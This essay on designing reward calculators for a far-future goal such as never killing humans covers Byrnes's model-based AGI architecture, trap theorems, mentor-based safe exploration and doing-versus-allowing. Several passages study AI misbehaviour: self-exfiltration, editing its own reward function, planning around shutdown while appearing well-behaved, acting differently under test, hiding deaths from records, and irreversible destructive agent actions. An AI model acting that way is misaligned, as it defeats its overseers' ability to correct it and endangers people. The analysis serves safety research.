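# Reward-calculator designs for teaching an AI a far-future outcome, such as never killing humans

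## What a reward calculator is and what it can observe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. Researchers have used it to build systems that play chess and Go, balance poles and drive cars, and AI companies now use it in training language models. Every such system has a reward calculator, a piece of code that takes an input, such as the final position of a chess game or a sensor reading, and outputs the reward that the rest of the system learns from.

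A reward calculator for chess takes a few lines of code that give +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Writing one is much harder when the goal is an outcome that lies years ahead or that nobody can undo. Never killing humans presents both problems. A system can meet that goal only over its whole working life, and the first failure is final, so a reward given only after the outcome comes too late to teach it. The alternatives reward an earlier step, plan or thought according to how likely the outcome looks at that point. Much of the thinking about them comes from Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn the way he believes the brain does. Whether any of these designs is feasible depends first on what the calculator can observe.

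### The basic vocabulary

The learner, or agent, interacts with its environment in a loop. Each step of the loop, as Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the agent's current state. The agent chooses an action, which earns it a reward and leads to the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Barto, in a handbook chapter also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An episode is one run of the loop from start to finish, such as a game of chess. When the game ends, the board is reset and the agent plays another.

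The agent learns to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. The usual version is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps after the next one counts for about 37% of its full value.

Nobody can add up rewards that have not arrived yet, so many systems learn a value function, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the long-term reward to expect from a given state under a given policy. Some systems, called model-based, also use a model of how the environment behaves, which can predict the results of an action before the system takes it.

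### The parts of Byrnes's architecture

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes (2021) expects people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a model-based learner with four parts.

Three of the four parts learn. The world model starts from random weights, forms its own concepts from experience, and predicts what will happen. The planner puts together possible courses of action. The value function uses the world model's predictions to estimate how good a plan or situation would be. The fourth part is the reward calculator, which Byrnes calls the "reward function calculator". Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) treats it as more or less ordinary source code that humans write.

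In this system, the planner proposes a plan, the world model predicts the consequences, and the value function scores them. If the score is good enough, the system acts. The calculator then turns some of what happens in the world into rewards, which adjust the value function. Byrnes assumes the adjustment works by some extension of temporal-difference learning, a method that moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the state that follows. Byrnes states explicitly in *Reward function design* (2025) that the value function judges a plan while the system is considering it, and that the calculator comes in only after the plan has run, to correct the value function for future decisions.

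The value function also has to learn to value the means to a valued goal. If it scores "inventing a better microscope" highly, and the planner finds that a smaller laser would make the microscope possible, then it has to start scoring "inventing a smaller laser" highly too. This is one reason Byrnes thinks all three learning parts must keep learning after deployment. Another is that a system that picks up a new idea in conversation needs some way to learn when the idea is worth using. By default, he pictures one extremely long episode with no reset, though he doubts that shorter episodes would change much. At least one reader of the post expected that massive training in advance would make continual learning after deployment unnecessary.

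The same reader pointed out that the value function and the reward function should differ, whereas Byrnes's post had treated any difference between them as a fault. Suppose the calculator rewards an agent for being high up. At the top of a playground slide, the reward is high but the value is low, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. A value function is correct when it matches the expected sum of rewards, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible outcomes. Byrnes agreed and changed the wording.

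The reward calculator is tiny compared with the machinery around it, but changing it can change what the system learns to do. If the +1 and −1 were swapped in AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, it would get better and better at losing, as Byrnes notes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). If the reward were always 0 in MuZero, a related program that learns its own model of the game, it would produce random outputs forever, according to Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook will typically spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. The chapter headings of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fit that description fairly well: value-based methods, policy-based methods, model-based methods, multiple agents, and language models.

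### Why the calculator and the value function take different inputs

Programmers choose the reward calculator's inputs. The examples in *My AGI Threat Model* include whether someone is pressing a reward button, whether the answers to some math problems are correct, and camera and microphone data processed by a trained classifier. The value function, by contrast, must take as input the world model's latent variables, which are the internal quantities that encode the concepts the system has learned.

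The value function and the reward calculator can each evaluate things that the other cannot. A person can like football because "football" is a concept in that person's world model, and can dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, though no sensor reading or button press corresponds to that idea. The reward calculator may well reward a pattern in the sensory input that the agent has never conceived of. Until that pattern turns up, the agent cannot plan to bring it about, because the value function has no concept of it to score.

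Here, an AI "wants" something if its value function scores it highly and its planner works toward it. An AI can therefore want, or want to avoid, things that its reward calculator could never evaluate. For example, an AI in charge of machinery may form the concepts "someone dies here nine years from now" and "the inspectors never find out". Its value function will score both, even though a calculator wired to pressure gauges can't evaluate either.

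Early in training, the world model has no concept of a human death, so programmers cannot connect the reward calculator to one. Later it may have such a concept, but the concept will be unlabeled, and someone must first work out which latent variables correspond to a human. Byrnes calls this tricky and complains that mathematical proposals for an AI's goals usually gloss over it.

He uses a spider to illustrate the limits of direct detection. Evolution could give an animal a circuit that detects a large spider in its field of view, but not one that directly detects a nearby spider that is out of sight, because a hidden spider produces no fixed pattern in the senses. If the animal's only penalty came from the first circuit, it would eventually learn to avoid the penalty by closing its eyes.

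### A chemical plant

To compare the alternatives, we can imagine an AI that manages maintenance at a chemical plant for ten years and has to choose between two plans.

Under Plan A it carries out every inspection in full. The plan earns 10 units over the decade, with a 0.01% chance that an accident kills a worker. Under Plan B it defers inspections, which saves money and brings the earnings to 12 units, with a 1% chance of a death. The designers put the cost of a death at 1,000 units. Ignoring discounting, the expected values are:

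- Plan A: 10 − 0.0001 × 1,000 = 9.9
- Plan B: 12 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 2

Plan A is much better than Plan B. Yet nobody dies in 99 of every 100 plants that follow Plan B, and their owners finish the decade 2 units ahead of those who follow Plan A. The ranking also depends on the estimated probabilities. Plan B ranks higher if the estimator puts its risk below 0.21% instead of at 1%.

### When the calculator can act

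There are four moments at which a calculator could issue a reward in this case, and each asks for a different kind of input.

| Moment | What the calculator must be able to read | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| When the outcome occurs | The outcome, or a trustworthy record of it | The accident register |
| After each action | The action and the state that follows | A work order and the next gauge readings |
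| When the AI proposes a plan | The plan, in a form open to inspection, and the probability of the outcome if it goes ahead | The ten-year inspection schedule, with a figure for the chance of a death |
| During a thought | Written reasoning or internal activity | A passing idea that skipped valve checks would free up the budget |

Rewarding the AI for the outcome (outcome reward) and rewarding it after each action are both standard practice. Rewarding after each action gives the AI much more frequent feedback, but the calculator can use only what is visible at that step. For example, a work order that defers a valve inspection looks the same whether the valve is sound or corroded.

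The usual reward calculator is "Markov", meaning it computes the reward from the current step alone. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that each of three ways of specifying a task allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov calculator cannot apply a rule like "never defer the same valve twice running" unless the state includes a record of the previous deferral. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for checking whether a suitable Markov reward exists for a given task and environment.

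A calculator that acts on plans could give a reward of 9.9 for Plan A and 2 for Plan B on the day the AI proposes them, before anything at the plant has gone wrong. The value function in Byrnes's architecture already scores plans, but the calculator's score would be the signal it learns from. Scoring a plan by simulating the whole future, running the ordinary calculator on the simulation and adding up the rewards would be difficult, because the calculator's output may depend on facts that are hard to predict, such as whether a person will be pleased with the result. Byrnes made this point to a reader who had suggested something similar as a reason why a planner that looks far enough ahead would need no separate value function. A death at the plant is also hard to predict, so the calculator needs a risk estimator to supply the 0.01% and the 1%. The reward will be no better than the figures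 from this estimator, which might be a trained model, a simulation, a human judge or another AI.

A calculator can also reward thoughts, including those that lead to no action. People have something like this, according to *Reward function design*. If you suddenly realize that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel pleasure at once, although nothing outside your head has changed. Machine learning has few parallels, the best known being the curiosity reward, which rewards an agent for encountering something new to it. Nearly all other calculators use only outward behavior and the state of the world, and Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist". To reward a thought, a calculator needs access to the AI's reasoning as it happens, for example through an interpretability system, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into terms people can use.

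### Which systems this applies to

Byrnes is writing about brain-like, model-based learners. He does not think this class includes today's language models, which learn mostly by imitation, from predicting text that people wrote. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) contrasts the two by explaining why each produces a given output during skillful work. He attributes 99% of the explanation for a language model's output to the fact that a human would have produced it in similar circumstances, whereas 99% of the explanation for a brain-like AI's output is that it belongs to a plan the AI wants to carry out, for reasons that go back to its rewards.

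Reinforcement learning nevertheless has a growing part in training language models. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, says it takes a high share of the computing power, with one guess at 20%, though for all he knows it could be more than half. Most of this is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the calculator is a program that checks an answer automatically, and he expects companies to do more and more of it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* cites the researcher Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison of machine learning to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top, and adds that reinforcement learning may take a larger share of the computing now that models work as agents.

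Byrnes still holds that a model gets most of its abilities from imitation. His main argument is that reinforcement learning, even with half the computing power, might account for only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model, by his estimate. He also cites Yue and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a model without reinforcement learning could usually solve the same problems as its trained counterpart if it had up to a thousand or so attempts, though he warns that such experiments used older, openly available models. A commenter objected that the amount of information is the wrong measure, because it takes many bits to store facts like which pastry a bakery is known for but perhaps very few to change what a model is trying to do.

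For the design of calculators the objection seems to me-

rit a good deal of weight, since the question there is where a model's goals come from. Byrnes concedes part of it. He regards the amount of reinforcement learning so far as comparatively small, and he thinks it has already been enough to cause obvious problems of the kind he expects from reward-driven systems.

Language models also change what a calculator can take as input. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that companies now have one model interpret a written specification, or a "constitution" of principles, to produce the reward for another. In 2021 Byrnes had set this possibility aside, reasoning that a calculator able to evaluate abstract ideas would presumably have to be an AGI itself. A language model is not an AGI by his standards, but it can score a written version of Plan B. It receives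 only the wording of the plan, not the internal activity that produced the wording, unless someone adds a tool for reading that activity.

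## Why a reward given when the outcome occurs comes too late

A reward calculator wired to the chemical plant's accident register makes no mistakes about deaths. But it issues its penalty only after somebody has died, and the usual complaint is that this is too late. The complaint runs together four claims:

- Someone is already dead, and after a bad enough disaster nobody may be left to correct the AI.
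- A penalty that the calculator has never issued has not shaped what the AI wants.
- The AI learns weakly and slowly from a penalty that arrives years after the mistake.
- "Never" has no date on which the AI has succeeded, so no moment comes at which to reward success.

Delay is a real problem, but it is the least serious one. Discounting shrinks a distant penalty, and after ten years of work orders it is hard to tell which one led to the death, but researchers have partial remedies for both. Even if a skipped inspection killed a worker within the hour, the penalty would come too late to save the worker, and the AI would have had no penalty before that first death. There would also still be no day on which the AI could be said to have succeeded at never killing people.

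### When nobody can correct the AI afterwards

If an AI kills one worker at one plant, its designers are still there to correct it. A penalty of 1,000 units comes too late to save that worker, but it can change how the AI behaves at that plant and at every other plant that uses it, which may prevent another death.

Some failures, such as human extinction, prevent their own correction. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the examples of an AI that plans to smuggle out a copy of itself and one that plans to edit its own reward function. He considers any later update to the value function "already too late" for plans like these.

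Developers of reinforcement-learning systems rely heavily on being able to try again. If a trained agent does something they didn't intend, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and start over. For example, one agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners scored points by spinning in circles while on fire, and its developers could have dealt with that by adding rewards for passing waypoints. Byrnes expects this process to keep working for quite a while and then fail rather suddenly. An AI that plans well enough will foresee a shutdown and plan around it, much as someone who suspects the cafeteria will be closed packs a lunch. Such an AI would behave well for as long as its developers could still correct it, so the outcome reward would give them no sign of a problem during that time.

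This argument assumes an AI that already wants something its developers do not want. We would need a separate reason to expect such an AI, but the argument does establish that a penalty after the outcome would not fix the problem.

AI agents already commonly make irreversible mistakes on a small scale. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 75% of the unsafe actions that agents took were irreversible, most often overwriting files, deleting data or destroying databases. In 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Noticing their first mistake did not help agents recover from it much. In software engineering, they recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it, and in general computer use they recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not. After mistakes like these, developers can at least restore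 a backup and retrain the agent.

### A penalty the AI has never received

Suppose two plants install the same AI with the same random starting weights. At one, the calculator outputs earnings minus 1,000 for each death. At the other, it outputs only earnings, because a programmer forgot the penalty for deaths. If events at the two plants run the same way, the calculators output the same number at every step until somebody dies, so the penalty has no effect on the value function either AI learns before then.

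This matters because the AI's goals depend on its value function. Byrnes adds that if part of the reward function has never had any effect, a capable AI that understands its own construction may permanently delete that part. If the AI later reaches a situation in which the penalty would have applied, the penalty will already be gone.

Many people similarly avoid a highly addictive drug they have never taken. Their reward system would score the drug as good, but their value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and the value function determines what they do. Some people also change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effect. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function and was relying on it would object.

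The claim is strictly true only of the penalty's own contribution. Value functions generalize, so an AI penalized for injuries may well assign a low value to deaths too, even if it has never caused one. An AI that can read its own code might also work out that causing a death would incur a penalty of 1,000. Whether this deters it depends on whether it wants reward, and an AI that does could also avoid the penalty by keeping the death out of the register.

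### Counting the trials

The numbers make it unlikely that the AI could learn never to kill humans from trial runs in which a few people die, even setting aside the ethics.

Under Plan B, which defers inspections, ten trial runs have a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of passing without a death. If they do, Plan B averages 12 units of reward, while Plan A, which almost certainly had no deaths either, averages 10. A learner that goes by these results picks the wrong plan. If there is one death in the ten runs, Plan B's average drops to −88. Plan B's true expected reward is 2, and no set of ten runs can produce an average close to that.

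The number of deathless runs needed to show that a plan is safe depends on how small a risk must be ruled out. If the risk per run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound on the risk is the p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Runs without a death | 95% upper bound on the risk per run |
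|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1%, the true risk of Plan B |
| 1,430 | 0.21%, the level at which Plan B would be as good as Plan A |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, the true risk of Plan A |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

Each run lasts ten years, so the three million runs in the last row amount to 30 million years of plant operation. Simulated runs are far easier to carry out, but they are useful evidence only if the simulation includes the ways people actually die. The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble real operation. That assumption fails if the AI behaves differently when it suspects a test, and three million trials are then no better evidence than ten trials.

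The problem is worse for a disaster that ends humanity. Nobody would be left to examine a record that included one, so every record people consult will show zero such disasters, whatever the risk was.

### "Never" has no finishing date

Unlike a game of chess, the goal of never killing humans has no end point at which it has been achieved. An AI fails as soon as it kills someone, but however long it goes without killing anyone, it could still fail later.

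In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) define a context as a set of finite histories and an event as a set of infinite ones. "Someone has died" can be a context, since a finite history is enough to establish it. They note that an event such as "nobody ever dies" may have no equivalent context. A reward calculator only reads finite histories, so it can detect a death but can't confirm that nobody will ever die.

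Rewarding the AI for each day without a death would give it something to learn from, but what it learned would depend on what it was doing on those days. Until the first death, an AI that follows Plan B receives exactly the same reward as one that follows Plan A. Under Plan B, the AIs at 99 plants in 100 would receive the reward for the full ten years and learn to value deferring inspections.

There is also a difficulty in the goal itself. If the chance of an irreversible failure at step t is ε_t, then the chance of surviving every step is the infinite product

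(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃)…

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) points out that this product goes to zero if the risk per step never falls below some fixed positive level, however small. Resetting the agent after a set number of steps caps the risk within each episode, which is one reason training with resets can look much safer than real use.

Plan A has only a 0.01% risk of a death per decade, but if 1,000 plants follow it for a decade, the chance of at least one death is 9.5%. Under Plan B, with a 1% risk per decade, that chance is above 99.99%. A single plant reaches even odds of a death after about 690 years under Plan B and about 69,000 years under Plan A. If repeated forever, both plans are certain to kill somebody, so a strict "never" can't be used to distinguish them in the long run, even though Plan B is a hundred times as dangerous. Designers would have to limit the total risk over a stated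 period or require the risk to shrink fast enough. For example, if Plan B's risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the chance that a single plant would never have a death would be 98%.

### Environments with traps

Reinforcement learning usually aims at a high average over many runs, but humanity gets only one run. The tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with cases in which the average over many runs differs from the average over time within a single run. For example, an agent might flip a coin at the start, then earn 1 per step forever if it lands heads and 0 per step forever if it lands tails. The average across many runs is 0.5 per step, but each run averages either 1 or 0.

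The coin has a trap on one side, a set of states that the agent can't leave. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter asked what happens without this assumption.

Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 and never restarts. It cannot rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They call it strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value achievable from its current situation. So an agent stuck in a trap where nothing it does makes any difference is acting optimally.

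The theorem's one assumption about the real environment is that no sequence of actions brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Under it, any event whose occurrence could be determined from the full record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Inaccessible means roughly that the agent no longer gets recognizable opportunities to bring the event about. The paper's title comes from the event "the agent gets destroyed". If that event becomes inaccessible, they describe the agent as incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself. The theorem applies equally to the event "the agent kills a person". Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal only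 on average over time.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent that has to do well in every computable environment must try everything. Suppose it has tried some course of action n times and now gives it up. There is a computable environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far, and in which try number n + 1 brings maximal reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again. If each try has at least a probability ε of causing the event, the chance of getting through N tries without causing it is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows.

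No working system is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and the theorem does not specify when anything will happen, so it does not predict that any particular AI will kill someone. It also does not cover agents that are willing to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a Bayesian agent, which weights possible environments by their probability, chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and an unknown action that may start giving 1 per step at some unknown time. At the start, trying the unknown action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the expected value of trying again is at most about 0.455, so the agent should keep taking the safe action.

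The theorem applies to learners that rely on trying actions to find out which are fatal. A learner that can get this information another way might do better.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. They prove that its probability of deferring goes to zero, and that in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, provided the mentor's true policy is among those it considers and its planning horizon stays bounded.

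Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The researchers add that only Mentee's exploration is safe, so it could still generalize badly and walk into a trap while acting on its own judgment.

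Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make avoiding catastrophe the whole objective. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

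The agent never observes these payoffs. Plaut and colleagues point out that in reality we see only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was. An outcome reward has the same limitation.

In place of payoffs, the agent has an assumption about similarity, which they call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a for that input, then for some constant L

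|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

In words, advice that the mentor gave in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

The paper's first theorem shows that if the agent's rate of asking for help goes to zero as the number of steps grows, its worst-case regret goes to 1, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, where advice about one doesn't help with the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but together they make a catastrophe nearly certain.

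The second theorem gives a positive result, but only if the mentor's policy is not too complicated. The policy must belong to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, which are standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be reasonably spread out, so that an adversary cannot pick the worst one each time. Under these conditions, a fairly simple algorithm makes both the agent's total regret and its rate of asking go to zero. The agent follows a learned policy in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones.

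Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with irreversible changes and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then chooses their own actions. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap, the agent's regret includes all the reward it loses from then on. Under much the same assumptions, the average regret per step still goes to zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks for help.

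The guarantee has considerable limits. Both the regret and the number of questions may grow as fast as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With 10 dimensions and a million steps, that is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor thinks Plan B is fine, the agent will learn Plan B. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is nearly always safe.

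Even so, this is the best formal answer to the trap theorem. It also supports the objection to late rewards, because the agent in both models learns from what the mentor shows it before it acts and learns nothing from the outcome.

### Where learning after the fact is enough

Most mistakes are not traps, and an outcome reward may be adequate for those. Paul Christiano (2021) tries to define the boundary in *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much by itself. What counts is how the AI behaves on average, over a period much longer than its developers need to gather new data and retrain it. When conditions change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but retraining fixes it before the total harm grows large.

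Let ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause, compared with the alternatives, if the AI behaves well afterward. Let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining can take a given decision into account, and let T be the total number of decisions. The aim is to finish within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned AI would have achieved. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows.

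The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with what is at stake. Suppose the plant's AI places 10,000 orders for spare parts, a bad order costs at most 0.01 units, and 30 orders go by before retraining takes effect. Leaving out the constant, the bound is 0.01 × 30 × 100 = 30 units over all 10,000 orders, a loss the owner could accept. If a bad decision instead kills someone, at a cost of 1,000 units, the bound rises to 3 million units, or 3,000 deaths.

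Christiano divides the alignment problem into two halves, the low-stakes case and the handling of catastrophes. The low-stakes condition requires, among other things, that no AI can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources. He has proved the bound only for a simple class of learning problems, those with convex losses, though he expects something similar for neural networks. A reader who later reviewed the post thought existing techniques had more or less solved the low-stakes half.

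Two of Christiano's caveats matter for slow outcomes. First, the right decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years, so the most we can ask is that the AI do as well as an aligned one by our best estimate at the time. Second, even if no single decision matters much, a situation can go badly wrong through many small steps that people don't understand. Today's agents show modest signs of this second pattern. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 23% of the 2,518 runs analyzed failed without any single decisive mistake.

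Whether a death counts as low-stakes depends on the goal. An operator who wants few deaths across thousands of plants can learn from each one and reduce the number over time. But if the goal is that the AI never kills anyone, the first death is already a failure.

### People avoid death without having died

One objection is that most people are careful to avoid death, even though no living person has experienced the penalty for dying.

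An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's theory of the brain, in which a mostly hardwired part, the steering subsystem, plays the role of the reward calculator. It rewards things that tend to lead to survival and reproduction, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. Beavers might get a reward for picking up sticks. Rewarding only survival or reproduction would come far too late, because by the time an animal could learn from those signals, it would be dead or would have failed to mate.

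Songbirds are a well-studied case. A young male's song benefits him only when it attracts a mate, but he gets feedback while he practices. His dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the song he has memorized from an older bird. When he sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals.

Our fear of death shows that rewards for the right intermediate things can teach a creature to avoid an outcome it has never experienced. But it is poor evidence that a learner can do without timely penalties, because we have had many of them, starting with pain.

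The outcome itself did shape the species. Animals with no fear of heights fell to their deaths, and their genes became rarer. In Christiano's terms this is a low-stakes process, because one animal's death makes almost no difference to the species and there are always more animals. AI developers can't copy it, because each trial would be a complete training run and the failures would include people being killed. Byrnes considers millions of large runs impossible.

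The intermediate rewards are not reliable either. An addictive drug can be highly rewarding and still shorten a person's life.

### Small harms and near misses

A second objection is that an AI could learn about large harms from small ones, as parents rely on children to do. Cohen and colleagues suggest that parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough to explore until the child's beliefs are accurate enough to avoid serious danger: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not."

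Penalizing leaks could provide far more data. Suppose that dangerous leaks at the plant are 100 times as frequent as deaths under either plan. Ten runs of Plan B would then produce about ten leaks, and ten runs of Plan A would most likely produce none. A calculator that penalized leaks could distinguish the plans after ten runs, while one that penalized only deaths might need hundreds.

Penalizing leaks works if leaks and deaths rise and fall together, and still do after the AI has learned to avoid the penalty. Plaut and colleagues mention the possibility of learning from bad experiences that stop short of catastrophe, such as when someone becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their 2025 model does not include this kind of learning, which they leave for future work.

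Some disasters may have no smaller version to learn from. If an AI hides its intentions until nobody can stop it, the only near misses are the attempts that somebody catches. In *Reward function design*, Byrnes worries that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. An AI that learns from its near misses might become harder to catch.

### What language models have already read

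Language models present the most difficult objection to the claim that an AI can't learn from penalties it has never received. They were trained on text that includes many statements that killing is wrong. They generally decline to help with a murder, although no reward calculator has ever penalized one of them for committing one.

Byrnes accepts this for language models but argues that it would not carry over to the AI systems he worries about. A language model learns by imitation, so its training turns what it observes directly into what it does. If it observes that people object to killing, it will tend to object too. An agent that learns from rewards can observe a behavior without adopting it. It can watch someone queue for ice cream and learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but that gives it a reason to queue only if it already likes ice cream. Similarly, it could learn everything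 about the human objection to murder without coming to share it.

If this is right, how far the objection succeeds depends on how much of an AI's behavior comes from imitation rather than reward. Even where imitation dominates, the other parts of the problem remain. We have reason to expect few killings from a model because of what it has read, but that doesn't measure a risk of one in a million, and the first death would be just as final. Plan B also doesn't look like killing. A language model in charge of the plant might refuse to harm a worker and still put off inspecting a valve, because it can't learn from anything it has read that this particular valve is corroded. If its calculator rewards earnings and counts accidents only once they are registered, it will usually have rewarded the model for putting off the inspection.

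## What "never killing humans" asks a calculator to measure

If the AI puts off inspecting a valve, and the valve later bursts and kills a worker, people may disagree about whether the AI killed anyone. A reward calculator can't leave the question open, because it has to output a number. The risk figures for the chemical plant, 0.01% for Plan A and 1% for Plan B, were for any accident that kills a worker. "Never killing humans" could refer to that event or to several others, and each gives the calculator a different quantity to measure:

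- Own-act risk is the probability that something the AI does kills someone.
- Overall risk is the probability that anyone dies, whatever the cause.
- Excess risk is how much more likely a death is under the plan than under some baseline, such as having no AI at the plant.
- Lifetime risk is the probability that the AI ever kills anyone, counting everything it has done and everything it will do later.

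### Four hard cases

Suppose the AI sees a worker collapse and raises no alarm, or locks the staff in a safe building for ten years to protect them. In the plant's clinic, it might have to decide whether to give a drug that kills 0.1% of the patients who take it, for a disease that kills 30% of those who don't. Or a customer might ask it about toxic gases and use the answer to murder someone.

| Case | Own-act risk | Overall risk | Excess risk, compared with no AI | Lifetime risk |
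|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising no alarm | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty only if someone would have helped without the AI | No penalty |
| Confining the staff | No penalty | Favors confining them | Favors confining them | No penalty |
| Giving the drug | Favors refusing | Favors treating | Favors treating, if nobody else would | Favors refusing |
| Answering the customer | Depends on the meaning of "cause" | Penalty | Penalty only if the murder would have failed without the answer | Depends on the meaning of "cause" |

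The drug example shows how many deaths the wrong choice of quantity can cause. If the AI gives the drug to 1,000 patients, the drug kills about one of them, but if it refuses, about 300 die. Yet refusing keeps the risk that the AI's own acts kill someone at zero, while treating all 1,000 raises that risk to 63%.

An AI that watches a worker collapse and doesn't help allows harm rather than doing it. The philosopher James Rachels compared two men to test whether this difference matters. Smith drowns his young cousin in a bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) describes several replies, including Quinn's view that killing takes more to justify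 than letting die, although unjustified cases of each can be equally bad. A calculator that measured only the risk from the AI's own acts would give Jones a perfect score, so its designers would need a separate penalty for failing to help.

They would also need a way to tell doing from allowing. Checking whether the AI issued a command is not enough, because someone can do harm by failing to act or allow it by acting. An actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up, and a donor can let a child starve by phoning a lawyer to cancel a payment. At the plant, deferring an inspection might mean issuing a work order or just not issuing one, and it's hard to see why that difference should decide whether the AI killed the worker.

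A seemingly simpler test is to use a baseline and check whether the person would have died if the AI had not been there. Woollard and colleagues give counterexamples in both directions. In one, a king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test counts the king as a killer, although he only let his brother die. It would likewise count an AI as a killer if the AI replaced a night watchman and ignored a collapsed worker whom the watchman would have helped. In the other example, an SS officer called Franz tortures someone to death, but his colleague Hans would have done it if Franz had stayed at home. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death. An AI company could use the same excuse for anything its system did that a competitor's system would have done anyway.

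None of the four quantities penalizes confining the staff. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) warns of a similar loophole, in which an AI that may not kill people makes them so miserable that they kill themselves. Overall risk is also a problem over long periods because everyone eventually dies, so the designers would have to measure it only for certain people over a certain period. If they instead told the AI to minimize deaths over the next two centuries, it would have a reason to prevent births.

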